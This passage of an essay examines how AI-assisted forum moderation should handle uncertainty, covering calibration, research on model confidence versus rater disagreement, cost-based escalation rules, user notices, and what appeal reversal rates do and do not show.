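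These problems need different responses. If a fact is missing, someone should look for it, and a second opinion from someone who has read only the same six exchanges won't help much. If moderators would disagree, more searching may not help, and someone with authority has to decide. The harm a mistake would do determines how sure the forum should be before it acts, but it isn't a form of doubt.

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more information or a better model could reduce it, and aleatoric if neither could, but they don't apply the terms consistently. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes genuine disagreement between experts as aleatoric, while *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for missing context, which somebody could often supply. A moderator does better to say plainly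 what is missing or disputed.

Bachar and colleagues built a system that partly does this. Their language model can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", the last for cases that the policy does not settle. They propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using those with an inconclusive definition to improve the guidelines. For Colin, "inconclusive evidence" would be useful only if the model also named the missing evidence, since a senior reviewer who has just the thread is no better informed than a junior one.

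### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to a hundred decisions and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers group decisions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was correct:

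ECE = sum over groups of (decisions in group ÷ all decisions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model judges 100 threads. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A well-calibrated model can still be a poor moderator. In Hu's tests, the model with the lowest calibration error of the five he ranked missed 54% of harmful items. An average calibration error can also hide serious overconfidence on one type of item. The model that flagged 85% of harmless items was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful ones (an error of 0.03) but severely overconfident on harmless ones (0.73). If a forum used this model, its confidence scores would be most misleading for harmless posts.

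All six general-purpose models that Hu tested for calibration were overconfident. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. It cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decisions or the order of cases from least to most certain. A forum that sends the least certain tenth of its cases to a person would therefore send the same cases after scaling. The correction matters when a forum uses a fixed probability threshold, as it would under the escalation rule below.

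These calculations assume that each case has a correct answer. Suppose that six in ten of the forum's moderators would sanction Colin. A model that perfectly predicts how the moderators split would give "sanction" a probability of 0.6. But if the forum records the majority decision as correct, then over a hundred threads that each split six to four, the model would be right every time with a confidence of 0.6, and its calibration error would be 0.4. To reduce the error to zero, it would have to report certainty about cases that divide the moderators.

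*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used pairs of sentences whose logical relationship 100 people had judged to test an ideal predictor that always gave the exact split of human answers. Measured against majority votes, its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. Tao and colleagues showed that temperature scaling, the standard repair for poor calibration, can make a model's calibration to human disagreement worse. On data constructed so that one group of cases split people 70 to 30, it cut the error measured against majority votes from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error measured against the real split from 6.26% to 9.64%.

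A forum can avoid the problem by defining the probability as the share of its moderators who would sanction someone. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen person's answer per case worked as well for calibration as the full distribution of answers, as long as nobody replaced it with the majority's answer. A forum could therefore have just one randomly assigned moderator judge each case in a sample, and calibrate the AI against those judgments. It should not use the final decisions in its log, because those reflect the judgment of whoever acted last.

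The people running a forum also want to know whether a user is actually acting in bad faith, but nobody has a record of people's real motives to calibrate a model against. As with Wikipedia's goodfaith scores, a calibrated 0.6 can therefore mean that 60% of moderators would call Colin a sealion, not that there is a 60% chance he is one. An AI moderator that reports the number should explain this.

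### Whether confidence drops when people disagree

A model's confidence would still be useful if it dropped on the comments that divide people. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, published in October 2026, Karan Yadav of Google tested whether it does, using 142,658 comments from the public Civil Comments collection. Each comment comes with the share of human raters who called it toxic, so Yadav could identify the quarter of comments that divided the raters most. He chose a sample with a higher proportion of disputed comments than the full collection.

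The main model in the study is an unnamed commercial one that returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. Yadav treated the model as uncertain when its probability of toxicity was close to 0.5. He used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the Wikipedia tests, to assess how well this uncertainty picked out the disputed comments. Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed comment gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen comment from the rest. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.46. For example, the model gave a 0.96 probability of toxicity to a comment thanking somebody for "clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of the raters agreed that it was toxic. Asking the model again would not have exposed the dispute, because its answers to repeated questions barely changed.

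Yadav got a much better result by splitting the question. In the same request, the model also estimated whether the comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. For each of these six probabilities he calculated the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This uncertainty measure is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain either way. The average of the six scored 0.75 at finding disputed comments. A model can be certain that a remark is toxic but uncertain whether it is an insult, a threat or an attack on a group. Raters tended to disagree about such remarks.

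The improvement depends heavily on the sub-questions. Yadav also asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. These three questions are closer to judging bad faith than the other six, and their average entropy scored only 0.52. The original six also scored 0.52 on a different collection of 7,599 comments labelled for hate speech. The gain was smaller even on 435 comments from Civil Comments that Yadav used to compare several systems, where the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.61. On the same 435 comments, Perspective, a Google toxicity classifier trained on Civil Comments, scored higher with its own confidence (0.75) than with sub-questions (0.68).

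A forum could try the method on sealioning by asking whether somebody had already answered the question, whether the next question repeated it, and whether the other person had asked to stop. These questions are guesses about what divides moderators, and the study used toxicity labels, so the forum would have to test them on its own disputes.

Yadav also compared the cheap model with 14 frontier models on 56 comments. The cheap model recognised toxic comments about as well as 13 of the frontier models, although a sample this small could easily hide a real difference. The comparison did not test whether the frontier models' confidence drops when people disagree.

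The following month, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) examined this for one recent model in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the raters' votes. Its predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.62 at identifying the comments that had split the raters, mostly no better than a model that only counted words. Smaller models trained on the raters' labels reached 0.67 at best.

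GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller trained models disagreed with the majority on 30–45% of the disputed comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. With three raters, a disputed comment always splits two to one, so a rater picked at random is in the minority a third of the time. The models therefore did about as well on disputed comments as one more person would have, and their higher disagreement rate there doesn't show a steep drop in quality.

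In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small, older models on four collections of moderation data and found, more encouragingly, that uncertainty rose with disagreement among raters. But the two larger models were more confident than the two smaller ones when they chose a label that no human rater had chosen, so high confidence did not guarantee that even one person would have agreed.

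A model's confidence is a better guide to its mistakes than to disputes. When Hu excluded the half of the items that each model was least confident about, every model's error rate fell on the rest, though by very different amounts. A forum can reasonably use low confidence as a reason to check a decision, but it shouldn't treat high confidence as a sign that its moderators would agree.

### When to escalate

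Yadav's study also includes a way to bring in the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a message violates the policy. If the forum leaves the message up, it makes a mistake with probability *p*. If it removes the message, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. Escalation, which means sending the case to a person, has a fixed cost. The expected costs are:

leave: (cost of a wrongful omission) × *p*

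remove: (cost of a wrongful removal) × (1 − *p*)

escalate: cost of human review

The forum should choose whichever is lowest. Escalation costs less than leaving the message up when *p* is greater than the review cost divided by the omission cost. It costs less than removal when 1 − *p* is greater than the review cost divided by the removal cost. Both conditions hold when:

review ÷ omission < *p* < 1 − review ÷ removal

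Suppose a wrongful removal carries a loss of 3, a wrongful omission 1 and a human review 0.3. The AI moderator should then leave a message up if the probability of bad faith is below 0.3 (0.3 ÷ 1), remove it if the probability is above 0.9 (1 − 0.3 ÷ 3) and escalate it in between. At Colin's 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 for leaving his message up and 1.2 for removing it, so a review, at 0.3, is the best option. If no reviewer were available, the forum should leave the message up, because removal has the lower expected loss only above 0.75.

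The range moves with the costs:

| Wrongful removal | Wrongful omission | Human review | Escalate when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 or more | never |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.10 and 0.70 |

If human review becomes more expensive, the range of probabilities that require it narrows from both ends. If the forum considers wrongful removal more harmful, only the upper limit rises, so it removes fewer messages automatically but still ignores the same ones. If it considers wrongly leaving a message up more harmful, only the lower limit falls, and a person reviews more of the weaker complaints. The harm assigned to each error should also depend on the sanction. Hiding one message written by a sincere person does little harm, but banning them does a great deal,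 so a probability of 0.92 might justify hiding the message automatically but still require a person to review a ban.

Under the formula, the cases that divide people are not always the ones worth escalating. In his main example, Yadav set the penalty at 5 for a wrongful omission, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review, so a comment was worth escalating when *p* was between 0.1 and 0.5. He used the share of raters who called a comment toxic as *p*. A comment that split them evenly was therefore at the top of the range, where removal and review had the same expected penalty.

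Yadav then compared ways of choosing which comments to escalate, using a measure that combines the cost at every level of automation (lower is better). The model's own confidence scored 0.504, the sub-questions 0.542 and random choice 0.546, while a perfect choice would have scored 0.417. The model's confidence therefore saved more money than the sub-questions, even though it was useless for finding disputes. It also did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of costs he tried.

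This was partly luck, as Yadav points out. The model overestimated toxicity so much that when it gave a probability of 0.5, only about 24% of raters had called the comment toxic. With those costs, automatic removal becomes better than leaving a comment up once the actual probability of toxicity reaches 17%, so the comments on which the model seemed most uncertain happened to be close to the point where the decision changes. A forum with calibrated probabilities can apply the formula directly, without relying on this coincidence. Without calibration, the formula can lead to bad decisions. When the model gave a probability of 0.97, an average of 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. With the costs in the first row of the table, a forum that trusted the 0.97 would automatically remove comments that it would send to a person if it used the 49%.

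The formula also treats the reviewer's decision as final and free of error, but reviewers can misjudge sincerity too, which makes escalating a case less valuable. If their mistakes add an average cost of 0.2 per case, the true cost of escalating is 0.5, and the range in the example shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.83.

Giving a wrongful removal a weight of 3 is a value judgment that data cannot settle. It means the forum considers silencing one sincere person as bad as leaving three targets unprotected. Another forum might reverse that ratio. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a mistake from the revenue a business would lose when customers left because of undetected errors. That is sensible for a service with paying clients, but it is still a choice about whose losses count. If Ines is not a customer and leaves quietly, that measure records no loss. A forum that uses such a formula should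 publish its ratio and say who chose it, because the ratio will decide many cases before any moderator reads them.

### Five perspectives from one model

Another way to find contested cases is to have a model judge each one from several points of view. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, five prompts, each with a different priority: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each resulting "agent" decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

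The researchers then checked whether at least four of the five agents had reached the same decision and whether their justifications were similar. They measured similarity with software that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The table shows how often each of the four possible patterns occurred in 1,000 comments from a collection labeled for hate speech, and how much the human raters had disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

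| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in the last pattern, in which the agents raise similar considerations but reach different decisions. They suggest that it may indicate a conflict of values, because the agents seem to understand the comment in the same way. Together, the four patterns identified the quarter of comments that had most divided the raters with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for one agent's stated confidence. Measuring only how evenly the five agents' votes were split had an AUROC of 0.66, so including the justifications improved the result. Results were similar with two other models.

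The method is not ready to be used for choosing which comments a forum escalates. The agents split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so escalating every split would save little work. Escalating only the last pattern would mean 127 reviews, but about 250 comments were in the most disputed quarter, so the forum would miss nearly half of them even if all 127 reviewed comments were in that quarter. The researchers had also expected the cases where the agents agreed for similar reasons to be the safest to automate. But human raters disagreed more about those cases than about the ones where the agents agreed for different reasons, although 41 comments are too few to be sure.

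The free-expression agent tends to vote to keep a comment because its prompt emphasises free expression. When it disagrees with the harm agent, this shows that the decision depends on which priority comes first, but not how many moderators hold each priority. A three-to-two vote for removal therefore does not mean that 60% of moderators would remove the comment. Adding two more prompts could change the vote without anybody in the community changing their mind. All five agents also share one model's knowledge, so if the model misses a local joke, they will probably all miss it. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents the same prompt, the method's advantage disappeared, so the advantage came from the researchers' choice of perspectives.

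One of Wawer and Chudziak's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a disagreement comes from missing facts or conflicting values. The comment complained that unnamed people had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The harm and community agents voted to remove it, while the free-expression and legal agents voted to keep it. Human raters were also deeply divided. Some may have been weighing harm against political speech, but others may have pictured different people, since nobody could tell who the comment was about. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these explanations. A forum could try to distinguish them by finding the missing fact and running the agents again. If the agents are given Colin's history and all five then agree, their earlier split was about facts.

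### Predicting how people would judge

A model can also be trained or asked to predict directly how people would split. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that starts with comments labelled by many different people. The system's operator decides the makeup of the jury, for example by reserving half the seats for women or for members of a group that a comment targets. The system repeatedly draws people who fit that makeup from the data, predicts how each would label a new comment and reports the typical verdict. A forum could use this to predict how newcomers and long-standing members would each judge Colin. The jury's makeup is a choice about whose judgment counts, much like the choice of costs, and an advantage of jury learning is that somebody has to state that choice.

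The prediction is only as good as the model of each juror, and individual people are hard to predict. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that 15 teams entered. One task was to predict which of 506 raters would call a reply on Twitter or Reddit ironic. Always guessing the most common answer was wrong 31.6% of the time. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, and no other team clearly did better than guessing the most common answer.

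Teams did better at predicting the overall split. The winner's estimate of the share of raters who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for a fixed guess. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier judgments helped a great deal, while age, gender and similar details hardly helped. Every rater in the test had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system could predict a new moderator's judgments.

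Asking a language model what share of people would choose each label may be enough. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this with asking for one answer ten times and counting the results. Asking for the share gave better predictions in more than 90% of 120 comparisons. They also found that models trained to reason through problems with a single correct answer were usually worse than ordinary models at predicting the split on highly disputed items. Those models date from early 2025, but the result is a reason to check whether a newer model that is better at predicting the majority's answer has become worse at recognising when a minority would disagree.

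The newest results give reason for caution about all these methods. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained smaller models on the share of votes, the predictions moved closer to the raters on disputed comments and further away on unanimous ones, mostly because the models had become less extreme about everything. The models still could not reliably identify the comments people disagreed about, and Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that flagging contested content for human review remains an open problem.

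Conformal prediction returns a set of possible decisions instead of a probability. A forum first runs its model on a sample of old cases and records the probability the model assigned to the moderators' actual decision. Suppose this was at least 0.3 in about nine cases out of ten. For each new case, the system then keeps every decision to which the model assigns at least 0.3. If the model assigns 0.6 to sanctioning Colin and 0.4 to leaving him alone, the system keeps both decisions and sends the case to a person. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, it keeps only the sanction. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the set will include the moderators' decision about 90% of the time.

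Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, combined this with a separate prediction of how much raters would disagree. Their system sends a comment to a person if both labels remain possible or if the predicted disagreement exceeds a limit the moderators set. The separate prediction is useful because a model can predict the majority's label with high confidence and also predict that a large minority of raters would disagree.

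The 90% figure is an average over all cases, so the sets could be right nearly always for spam but much less often for sealioning. It depends on new cases resembling old ones, which trolls have a reason to prevent. It also assumes that each case has one true label. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on images of skin conditions in which sets based on majority votes fell short of the intended coverage by up to ten percentage points once doctors' disagreement was counted. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) adopts that work's remedy of calibrating with several people's labels for each case where they exist. Even then, the guarantee applies only to what moderators would decide, including any mistakes they would make.

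### What to tell the reviewer, the user and the public

No method reliably reduces these kinds of doubt to one number, so an AI moderator should report each kind separately, in words where possible. Different people also need different parts of the report.

| | Reviewer | Colin and Ines | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Which facts are missing, and where to look for them | Any fact that could change the decision and that they could supply | How often cases lack important facts |
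| Likely disagreement | The predicted split, and how accurate such predictions have been | Whether the decision was close, and on what point | How often moderators disagree when they judge the same case separately |
| Cost of mistakes | The costs the forum has set for this sanction | What the sanction does and how long it lasts | The costs, and who chose them |
| Probability | The calibrated figure, with what it measures | None | How well stated probabilities have matched moderators' decisions |

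The AI moderator should list the missing facts before its predicted split, because a reviewer who finds that Colin asked the same questions in five other threads may not need a prediction. The reviewer should also record a first opinion before seeing the split, to avoid copying it.

The figure of 0.6 is of little use to Colin, who would probably take it as the chance that he is a liar, which it does not measure. He also has no way to challenge a number, whereas he could dispute a claim that he asked the same question twice, or point to a reply in which he accepted an answer. Public review of individual threads would invade people's privacy, but the public can still judge whether the forum's probabilities mean what the forum says they mean.

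### A sample notice

The notice below assumes that the forum has a rule against continuing to address someone who has ended a conversation, and that a person approved the AI moderator's recommendation.

> We have hidden your last message in the Harbour Road thread. Ines had written that she was finished with the conversation, and you then replied to her with another question. Rule 6 asks members to stop addressing someone who has said this. We have not judged why you asked. Your other questions are still in the thread, including the unanswered one about whether the hospital figures cover Harbour Road, and you are welcome to ask other members about it. Our AI moderator recommended hiding the message, and Priya, a moderator, agreed. It was a close decision, because you may have meant the message for everyone in the thread. This does not count as a warning, and you can keep posting. If we have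 misunderstood what happened, you can reply to this notice within 14 days, and a different moderator will look at the thread and make a final decision.

Colin can check every statement about his conduct against the thread. He also learns from the notice what was doubtful about the decision, so he has something specific to answer. Ines should receive a matching notice so she knows the forum acted on her report without endorsing her view of Colin's motives.

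This wording is honest only if the decision rested on what Colin did after Ines withdrew. If the forum bans him because it believes he never wanted answers, it should tell him so instead of citing a rule about replies. It should also give its evidence, for example that he asked four other members the same questions and ignored their answers. Because this notice would assert a motive, the forum should require much stronger evidence before sending it.

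### Gaming and authority

One objection to admitting doubt is that it helps the people the rule is meant to stop, as do the explanations Techdirt's commentary warned about. If Colin knew that the forum acts automatically on scores above 0.9, he could reword a message until it scored 0.89. He could also make his conduct just ambiguous enough to need human review every time, which would wear down the moderators as well as Ines.

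The objection is a good reason to keep individual scores private, since a score lets someone test one wording after another. It is a weaker reason to withhold an explanation of what a person did. If Colin learns that he must not address Ines after she has left the conversation, he can avoid the sanction by leaving her alone, which is the purpose of the rule. Some people will look for loopholes, and the forum still needs a standard for dealing with them. The forum can also limit each person to one further review per decision, so that nobody gains much by prolonging a doubtful case.

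Publishing the numerical weights given to mistakes and review is riskier, because someone who knows them can work out which scores lead to escalation. But a person who doesn't know their own score gains little from knowing that the limit is 0.9. If members do start to exploit the limits, the forum could publish the ratio between the weights for the two kinds of mistake and keep the weight for review private.

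The other objection is that people won't respect a moderator who admits that a decision was close. Colin may refuse to accept the decision, and Ines may feel that the forum only half believes her. Neither of the October studies tested notices on users, so they don't show how often this happens. Courts publish dissenting opinions and still expect people to obey their judgments, which suggests that an institution can admit disagreement without losing its authority. It helps if a notice is firm about the consequences, as the sample notice is about the hidden message and the deadline, and expresses doubt only about the point that was uncertain. A forum that claims certainty risks more when it has to reverse a decision, because Colin can then show everyone one notice that called him a sealion and another that withdrew the charge.

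## What do appeal outcomes show about contested decisions?

If Colin replies to the notice within 14 days, a different moderator will look at the thread. Suppose she decides that he was addressing everyone and restores his message. The first decision may have been a mistake, and Colin will probably take the reversal as proof that it was. But the two moderators may also have weighed the same facts differently, and a third might side with either of them.

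### Routes of appeal

On Reddit, a banned person appeals by writing to the moderators of the community they were banned from. Those moderators know the community well, but they are reviewing a colleague's decision or their own.

On a large platform, the appeal goes to the company, whose staff or software check the decision against its policy. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer this kind of appeal, and it also lets people take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body independent of the platform. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. The Centre charges users nothing. It asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies. Platforms must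 engage with the process in good faith, but they don't have to carry out the decision.

Meta must carry out the decisions of the Oversight Board, which it created and funded to review its moderation. The Board cannot hear every appeal, so it picks cases that could affect many people or that raise important policy questions, and Meta can also refer cases to it. Sometimes Meta reverses its decision as soon as the Board selects a case. The Board then publishes a shorter analysis of the original decision, called a summary decision in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Because the Board chooses its cases this way, the share of decisions it overturns is weak evidence about Meta's decisions in general.

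### The latest figures

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

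Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of those, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform in 1,714 of them.

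TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide between October and December 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

| Decisions | Reversed | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to platforms in the EU, first two years of the Act | Almost 50 million | 165 million appealed decisions | 30% |
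| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | 1,714 | 2,907 decisions | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, defaults included | 9,092 | 10,285 decisions | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, harassment and bullying, content removed | 17 | 40 decisions after review | 43% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, harassment and bullying, content left up | 29 | 79 decisions after review | 37% |
| TikTok worldwide, last quarter of 2025 | 8.36 million | 175.3 million removed videos | 4.8% |

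The difference between 59% and 88% comes entirely from defaults, cases in which the platform did not send the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the centre's first months, states that more than three-quarters of its decisions overturned the platform, and that figure also included defaults. A default shows that the platform failed to cooperate, but not whether its original decision was right.

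Defaults are especially common when someone has lost an account. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. Platforms may also fail to carry out a decision in the user's favour. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three campaigning organisations and knew of only a handful that they had carried out.

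None of these figures isolates bad faith. The closest category is harassment and bullying, which platforms sometimes use to enforce rules against trolling. In a May 2026 notice published in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), TikTok explained a removal for "Harassment and Bullying" by saying that it welcomes respectful disagreement but not "toxicity or trolling". The category also covers threats, humiliation and the publication of private details, so polite insincerity is probably a small part of it.

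Appeals Centre Europe overturned a smaller share of harassment decisions than of decisions overall, although one might expect more reversals in a category that depends so much on judgment. It overturned 43% of the harassment removals it reviewed, compared with 52% of all removals, and 37% of decisions to leave reported harassment up, compared with 63% of all decisions to leave reported content up. The harassment samples are small, and the removal figure, based on 17 reversals in 40 cases, has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 58%.

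The comparison with 63% is also misleading, because hate speech made up two-thirds of the left-up content the Centre reviewed. Campaigning organisations submitted many of those cases, and they presumably chose posts they thought clearly broke the rules. Outside hate speech cases, the Centre overturned 48% of decisions to leave content up.

The Centre's test may also favour the platform when a policy is vague. Reviewers check only whether a decision was consistent with the policy, so under a standard such as "no trolling" they could reasonably uphold either decision about Colin. A low reversal rate would therefore not show that moderators agree about such cases.

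### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform reverses 40. It has reversed 40% of the appealed removals but only 4% of all removals. A critic could accurately quote the first figure, and the platform the second.

Neither is the share of removals that were mistaken, because nobody has reviewed the other 900. Even if the reviewers were right about all 100 appeals, the total could be almost anything:

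| Mistakes among the 900 unappealed removals | Total mistakes | Share of the 1,000 removals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4% |
| 10% | 130 | 13% |
| 40%, as among the appeals | 400 | 40% |
| All | 940 | 94% |

To narrow this range, the platform would have to review some of the 900, preferably a random sample. It would also need to review posts it left up, since the 1,000 do not include them.

TikTok's 4.8% is the same kind of figure as the 4% in this example, and the Commission's 30% is the same kind as the 40%, so comparing them would not show that TikTok is more accurate than other platforms. Companies also decide which appeals count. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers people who appealed against decisions on posts they had reported on Tumblr, a blogging platform. Of 161 appeals, Tumblr classed 159 as invalid and rejected the other two. It could accurately report a rejection rate of either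 1% of all appeals or 100% of valid ones.

### Reversals without carelessness

Suppose that 1,000 threads are all as doubtful as Colin's, and that each competent reviewer has an independent 60% chance of finding bad faith in any one of them. The first reviewers sanction 600 people and leave 400 alone. If all 600 appeal to new reviewers, those reviewers will again find bad faith in 60% of the cases. They will uphold 360 sanctions and reverse 240, a reversal rate of 40%, even though every reviewer was careful and had the same evidence.

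If the targets in the other 400 threads also appealed, the new reviewers would find bad faith in 240 of them, reversing 60% of those decisions. The second reviewer would then disagree with the first in 480 of the 1,000 cases. The second reviewers are no more likely to be right than the first. If the 240 people who won their appeals faced a third reviewer, about 144 would be sanctioned again.

Using a panel of three reviewers instead of one would help only a little. If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of finding bad faith, a majority would find it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so the panel would still reverse about 35% of the sanctions, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. A larger panel would reflect the moderators' majority view more reliably, but most moderators could still be wrong about Colin.

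A high reversal rate can also come from careless moderators or from filters that remove posts for containing a harmless word. To distinguish these causes, a forum could compare its reversal rate with how often its moderators disagree when they judge similar cases separately. If the two rates are close, ordinary disagreement may explain the reversals, but if appeals succeed much more often than moderators disagree, the first decisions were probably hasty or made with too little information.

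A low reversal rate is also ambiguous. A reviewer who dislikes contradicting colleagues could uphold nearly every decision, which would make the forum's moderators appear to agree on a question that still divides them.

### Who appeals and who gives up

People decide whether to appeal for reasons that have little to do with whether a decision was right. They may not think an appeal is worth the trouble over one comment, but will try everything if they have lost a business. Some may not appeal because they expect to lose or don't understand what they did wrong.

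The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, announces a case that would not appear in appeal figures, because the account's owner never appealed. In February 2026 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and whose name included a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else, so Meta had to infer what its owner intended to do with it. Meta referred the case to the Board partly because such inferences are difficult.

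People whom a platform fails to protect can be even harder to count. The Oversight Board's first decision on an account ban, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either post promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board noted that somebody without such contacts would have had no recourse.

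Persistent bad-faith users distort the figures in the opposite direction, because an appeal gives them another chance to demand answers. Suppose a forum bans 100 people for sealioning, half of whom were sincere. All 50 sealions appeal, but only 10 of the sincere people do. A reviewer who could tell them apart perfectly would reverse 10 of the 60 decisions, or 17%, even though half of the bans were wrong. If the forum made appealing so tedious that 40 sealions gave up, the same reviewer would reverse 10 of 20, or 50%, even though the bans hadn't changed.

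### A field experiment with friction

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested whether requiring extra effort would discourage insincere appeals without discouraging deserving ones. The study took place on r/pics, a Reddit picture forum with more than 29 million members, where 880 banned people appealed between April and August 2022. The researchers randomly assigned about half to Reddit's usual process, in which moderators receive the message immediately. For the others, a bot hid the appeal until the person had completed a form.

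The form asked people to copy out the reason for the ban, describe the rule in their own words, explain their behaviour and say what they would do differently. They also had to identify which of five comments the forum would allow. Most people who completed the form took about five minutes or less. Human moderators still made every decision.

| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
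| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals submitted | 11% | 10% |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The form clearly saved moderators time. They had 70% fewer appeals to consider and granted almost as many. They also replied to 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60% under the usual process, so people who completed the form were more likely to hear from a human.

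It is less clear whether the form deterred people who deserved to win their appeals. The difference between 48 and 42 granted appeals could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial loss. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the share granted is from about 5.5 percentage points lower to 2.5 higher, so the form could have prevented up to half of the successful appeals.

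Atreja and colleagues conclude that the people who gave up were insincere or abusive. Abusive people gave up more often, abandoning 52 of the 57 appeals that software classed as toxic. But 259 people whose first messages were not toxic also gave up. To find out whether these people had weaker cases, the researchers trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether moderators would grant an appeal. People with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form. This shows that those who gave up wrote less like people whose earlier appeals had succeeded, but the same could be true of a sincere person who writes badly. The researchers also acknowledge that the English form may have discouraged second-language speakers.

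A successful appeal in this experiment also did not mean that the ban had been a mistake. One moderator said it was enough for someone to know the guidelines and promise to follow them. Moderators can forgive people they were right to ban, so a forum's reversal rate will include some correct bans.

The form suits clear violations better than disputed motives. It asks which rule the user broke and what they would do differently. If Colin was sincere, he could only answer that he broke no rule and would ask again, while a troll could express regret. A five-minute form is also a weak deterrent to a sealion, who relies mainly on patience. The experiment ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People can now have a language model write the answers in seconds, so a completed form is much weaker evidence of effort.

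The moderators also considered information outside the form. One described a banned user whose comments had received more downvotes than upvotes, and inferred that the person was trolling and "not engaging in good faith". The inference may have been right, but people with unpopular opinions also get downvoted.

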